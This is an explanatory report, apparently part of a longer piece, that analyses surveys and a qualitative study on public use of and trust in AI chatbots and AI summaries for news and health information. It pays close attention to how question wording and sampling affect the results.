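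In August 2024 the figure was 33%, but Pew asked then whether people had *ever used* a chatbot. That includes people who tried one once and gave up, so comparing the two figures probably understates the growth. Pew asked that question only of people who had heard of chatbots, but the 28% who had heard nothing about them are unlikely to have used one.

Many people also read AI-generated answers without opening a chatbot. In the February survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. Search engines show these summaries without users requesting them, so reading them is weak evidence of trust.

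Using chatbots for news is much rarer. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, reports that 10% of people worldwide use them for news every week, up from 7% in 2025, and that only 1% call AI their main source of news (*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, Digital News Report 2026). According to Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, weekly use for news stayed at 4% in the UK and 6% in the US.

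The polling company Ipsos found that over a third of people in the UK used generative AI weekly in 2025, up from a tenth in 2023.

### What people say about accuracy

Fewer people say they trust chatbots than use them, but the size of the gap depends on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* covers Americans who get health information from chatbots, among other sources. The full sample was 5,111 adults, surveyed from 20 to 26 October 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*. In October 2025, the BBC published a survey of 2,000 people in the UK alongside the audit of news answers. The EBU and BBC summarise the survey in their foreword. The Reuters Institute asked about trust in news from chatbots.

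| Survey | People | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, October 2025 | Americans who get health information from chatbots | Accuracy of that information | 18% call it extremely or very accurate |
| BBC, published October 2025 | UK adults | AI's ability to produce accurate summaries of information | Just over a third trust it, and almost half of those under 35 |
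| Reuters Institute, published June 2026 | People worldwide | News from AI chatbots | 20% trust it |
| Reuters Institute, published June 2026 | People in the UK | News from AI chatbots | 6% trust it |

The last two surveys in the table both include the UK, but one result is about six times the other. The difference in subject may explain much of the gap. News is contentious, and only 37% of people worldwide trust most news most of the time, whereas "summaries of information" could include a recipe or a long email. Reports of the BBC question also differ. In the EBU and BBC's foreword, people say they "completely trust" AI summaries, while the announcement in AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* has only "trust". If the question did include "completely", the result is even harder to reconcile with 6%.

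In the health survey, someone who considers the information fairly accurate would fall outside the 18%, so the other 82% did not all call it inaccurate.

Worldwide, 44% of chatbot users say they trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. These figures average to 20% if users make up about a tenth of the sample, so "users" probably means people who use chatbots for news.

The Reuters Institute suggests that trust affects whether people start using chatbots for news. That is plausible, but the correlation could also arise because people try a chatbot, find its answers useful and come to trust it. Their trust would then depend partly on whether they noticed its errors.

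### Blame when an answer misstates the news

If an assistant misreports a BBC article, a reader could hold either the assistant's developer or the BBC responsible. The BBC's survey asked about this, and Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, quotes the results:

- 36% said that AI providers should ensure the quality of the answers.
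- 31% said that the government or regulators should set and enforce rules.
- 23% said that news providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name, even if the AI made the error.

These shares add up to 90%, which suggests that each person chose one answer. More people named the AI company than the news organisation. But 35% also agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. This is higher than 23%, perhaps because someone can agree with that statement and still blame the AI company more.

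In the same survey, 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, which people may do badly. An experiment could show all participants a false summary with the BBC's name on it, tell half of them that the BBC's article was correct, and then ask everyone to rate the BBC. The BBC also has an interest in the survey's result, as it did in the audit's.

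Readers can reasonably lose some trust in a news source when an AI summary misstates its reporting. Someone who saw only Apple's false notification about Luigi Mangione, for example, couldn't tell whether the BBC or Apple's software had made the mistake.

### What users say about hallucinations

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* is a qualitative study of user trust based on an online questionnaire with mainly open-ended questions about ChatGPT. Between 6 December 2024 and 8 January 2025, 192 people filled it in, most of them in Germany or Switzerland. The researchers recruited them through their university's communication channels, LinkedIn and email.

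Volunteers recruited this way probably know more about language models than the public does. Of the 187 participants who used the models, 82% had already heard of hallucinations. The researchers argue that the participants were numerous and varied enough for the results to represent people from similar cultures, but a large and varied group of volunteers can still differ from the rest of the population.

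The responses ranged from no change in trust to a complete loss of it. The 31% who reported a significant loss included people who first learned about hallucinations from the example in the questionnaire. One of them had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and now wondered whether to stop using it altogether. Learning that such errors exist was enough to lower this person's trust, even though they had not found one in the summaries.

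Some of the 49% who reported no change had little trust in ChatGPT to begin with, such as the participant who wrote "I was very skeptical from the beginning". Others may never have noticed an error, since 18% of users said they had not experienced hallucinations and 14% weren't sure. If all of these users reported no change, they would make up about two thirds of the 49%. The paper doesn't give separate results for people who had experienced hallucinations, so it doesn't show how often people's trust stays the same after they notice an error.

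The study's main conclusion is that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the situation instead of distrusting models in general. The responses only partly support this. 11% described adjusting their trust in this way and 25% described checking more carefully when an error would have worse consequences, but 51% reported at least some loss of trust.

One participant said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". For important questions, the figure fell to 70–80%. An answer doesn't become less accurate when more depends on it, so the participant was probably describing reliance rather than trust.

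### Why people use answers they doubt

Convenience explains part of the gap between trust and use. Healthcare Dive reports that in Pew's October survey, nearly half of the people who got health information from chatbots called the tools very convenient, and over 40% said the information was easy to understand. Digital Health Insights' *Polls show consumers know AI in healthcare is more convenient than accurate* (2026) adds that many people worry about the cost of care and access to it. Someone who can't get an appointment for weeks may prefer a doubtful answer to none. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 39% of those who used chatbots for news gave speed as a reason.

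Pew Research Center's *About half of chatbot health users say the information they get* reports that, in a June 2026 survey, about half of the people who used chatbots for health called the information really helpful. But an answer can help without being reliable. For example, a patient might use it to prepare questions for a doctor, who can then correct any errors.

In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 42% of chatbot users asked chatbots for medical advice, while only 27% used them to get news. The risk of a serious mistake doesn't stop many people from asking medical questions, though they may treat the answers more cautiously.

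People could sensibly use a tool they don't trust if they checked its output. In the qualitative study, 38% of participants said they always checked, 51% checked selectively and 11% never did. The paper also cites a 2025 global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on outputs without checking their accuracy and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on them too much. If the 66% includes employees who only sometimes skip the check, the two studies roughly agree, because 62% of participants in the qualitative study didn't always check.

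People probably check outputs less than they say they do. Some participants said they always verified outputs but also admitted to accepting generated summaries uncritically. A summary should be one of the easier outputs to check, since the user usually has the source. Perhaps these participants thought of hallucinations as invented facts and assumed that a model can't make mistakes when it is given the text. Another participant similarly felt fairly safe because they only asked the model to shorten or rearrange texts they had written themselves.

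Several participants checked an answer only if it seemed wrong or strange. This can catch an absurd claim but miss a plausible error, such as "TechCorp exceeded expectations" in a summary of a report that it missed them.

Across 27 countries, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original story. This is a little under half of the users, though rounding makes the share uncertain. Among those who clicked through from chatbots, 51% said they wanted more detail, the most common reason. They were more likely than people who clicked through from search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news. The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember how often they click through or exaggerate it to make a good impression.

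People who don't know about an error have no reason to distrust the answer or check it. Even in the qualitative study's well-informed sample, 18% had not heard of hallucinations, and one participant wrote "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". But lack of awareness can't explain why some people use chatbots despite calling them inaccurate. Convenience explains this better, while unawareness may matter more for people who say they trust AI summaries completely.

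### Whether errors are eroding public confidence

The audit of news answers found a significant fault in 45% of them. In the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), deputy director general Jean Philip De Tender says that such failings endanger public trust, and argues that when people don't know what to trust, "they end up trusting nothing at all". The qualitative study shows that hallucinations can reduce some people's trust in a chatbot. Finding out whether they are reducing the public's trust would require at least two surveys, taken at different times, that ask the same question about accuracy.

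The Reuters Institute compares use with the previous year but gives its trust figures only for 2026. Other pollsters have repeated questions about AI that are sometimes taken as measures of trust, but these ask about something else:

| Question | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not too much or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 67% |
| Not too much or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 59% |
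| Open to AI as part of one's own medical care | 52% | 42% |

The first two rows come from Gottfried and colleagues. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026) reports the third, which is from a national poll by the Ohio State Wexner Medical Center. A patient could reject AI in medical care because of privacy concerns or a preference for human contact, without having an opinion on whether chatbots are accurate.

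Answers to the question about government show how misleading such trends can be. The share of Democrats without confidence rose by 20 points to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The change of president in January 2025 is a more likely cause than a change in chatbots' accuracy, which presumably didn't move in opposite directions for the two parties.

Worries about other effects of AI can also lower general trust in it. In the February survey, 71% of respondents expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 63% thought it was advancing too quickly. A person who fears losing their job to AI, or has read about a security breach, might tell a pollster that they don't trust AI and still believe the summaries it writes.

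Doubts about accuracy seem to keep some people away from chatbots. Among Americans who don't use them, six in ten called lack of interest a major reason, and concerns about privacy and accuracy came next. But these people may have learned of errors from the news rather than from experience, and some may never have trusted chatbots.

Researchers who repeated a question about accuracy would still have to allow for changes in who uses chatbots. Suppose 100 people in a town use chatbots for news and 44 of those people trust them. A year later, another 100 people have started using them because they are quick, but none of the newcomers trusts them. Trust among users has fallen from 44% to 22%, although nobody has changed their mind. If some of the 56 users who didn't trust chatbots had stopped using them instead, the share who trust them would have risen.

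Researchers could avoid this problem by following the same people for several years and asking each time how accurate they think the answers are, how much they use the models, and what errors they have noticed. They could then compare people who had noticed errors with people who hadn't. Trust could stay the same even if the answers were inaccurate, because people don't lose trust over errors they never notice.
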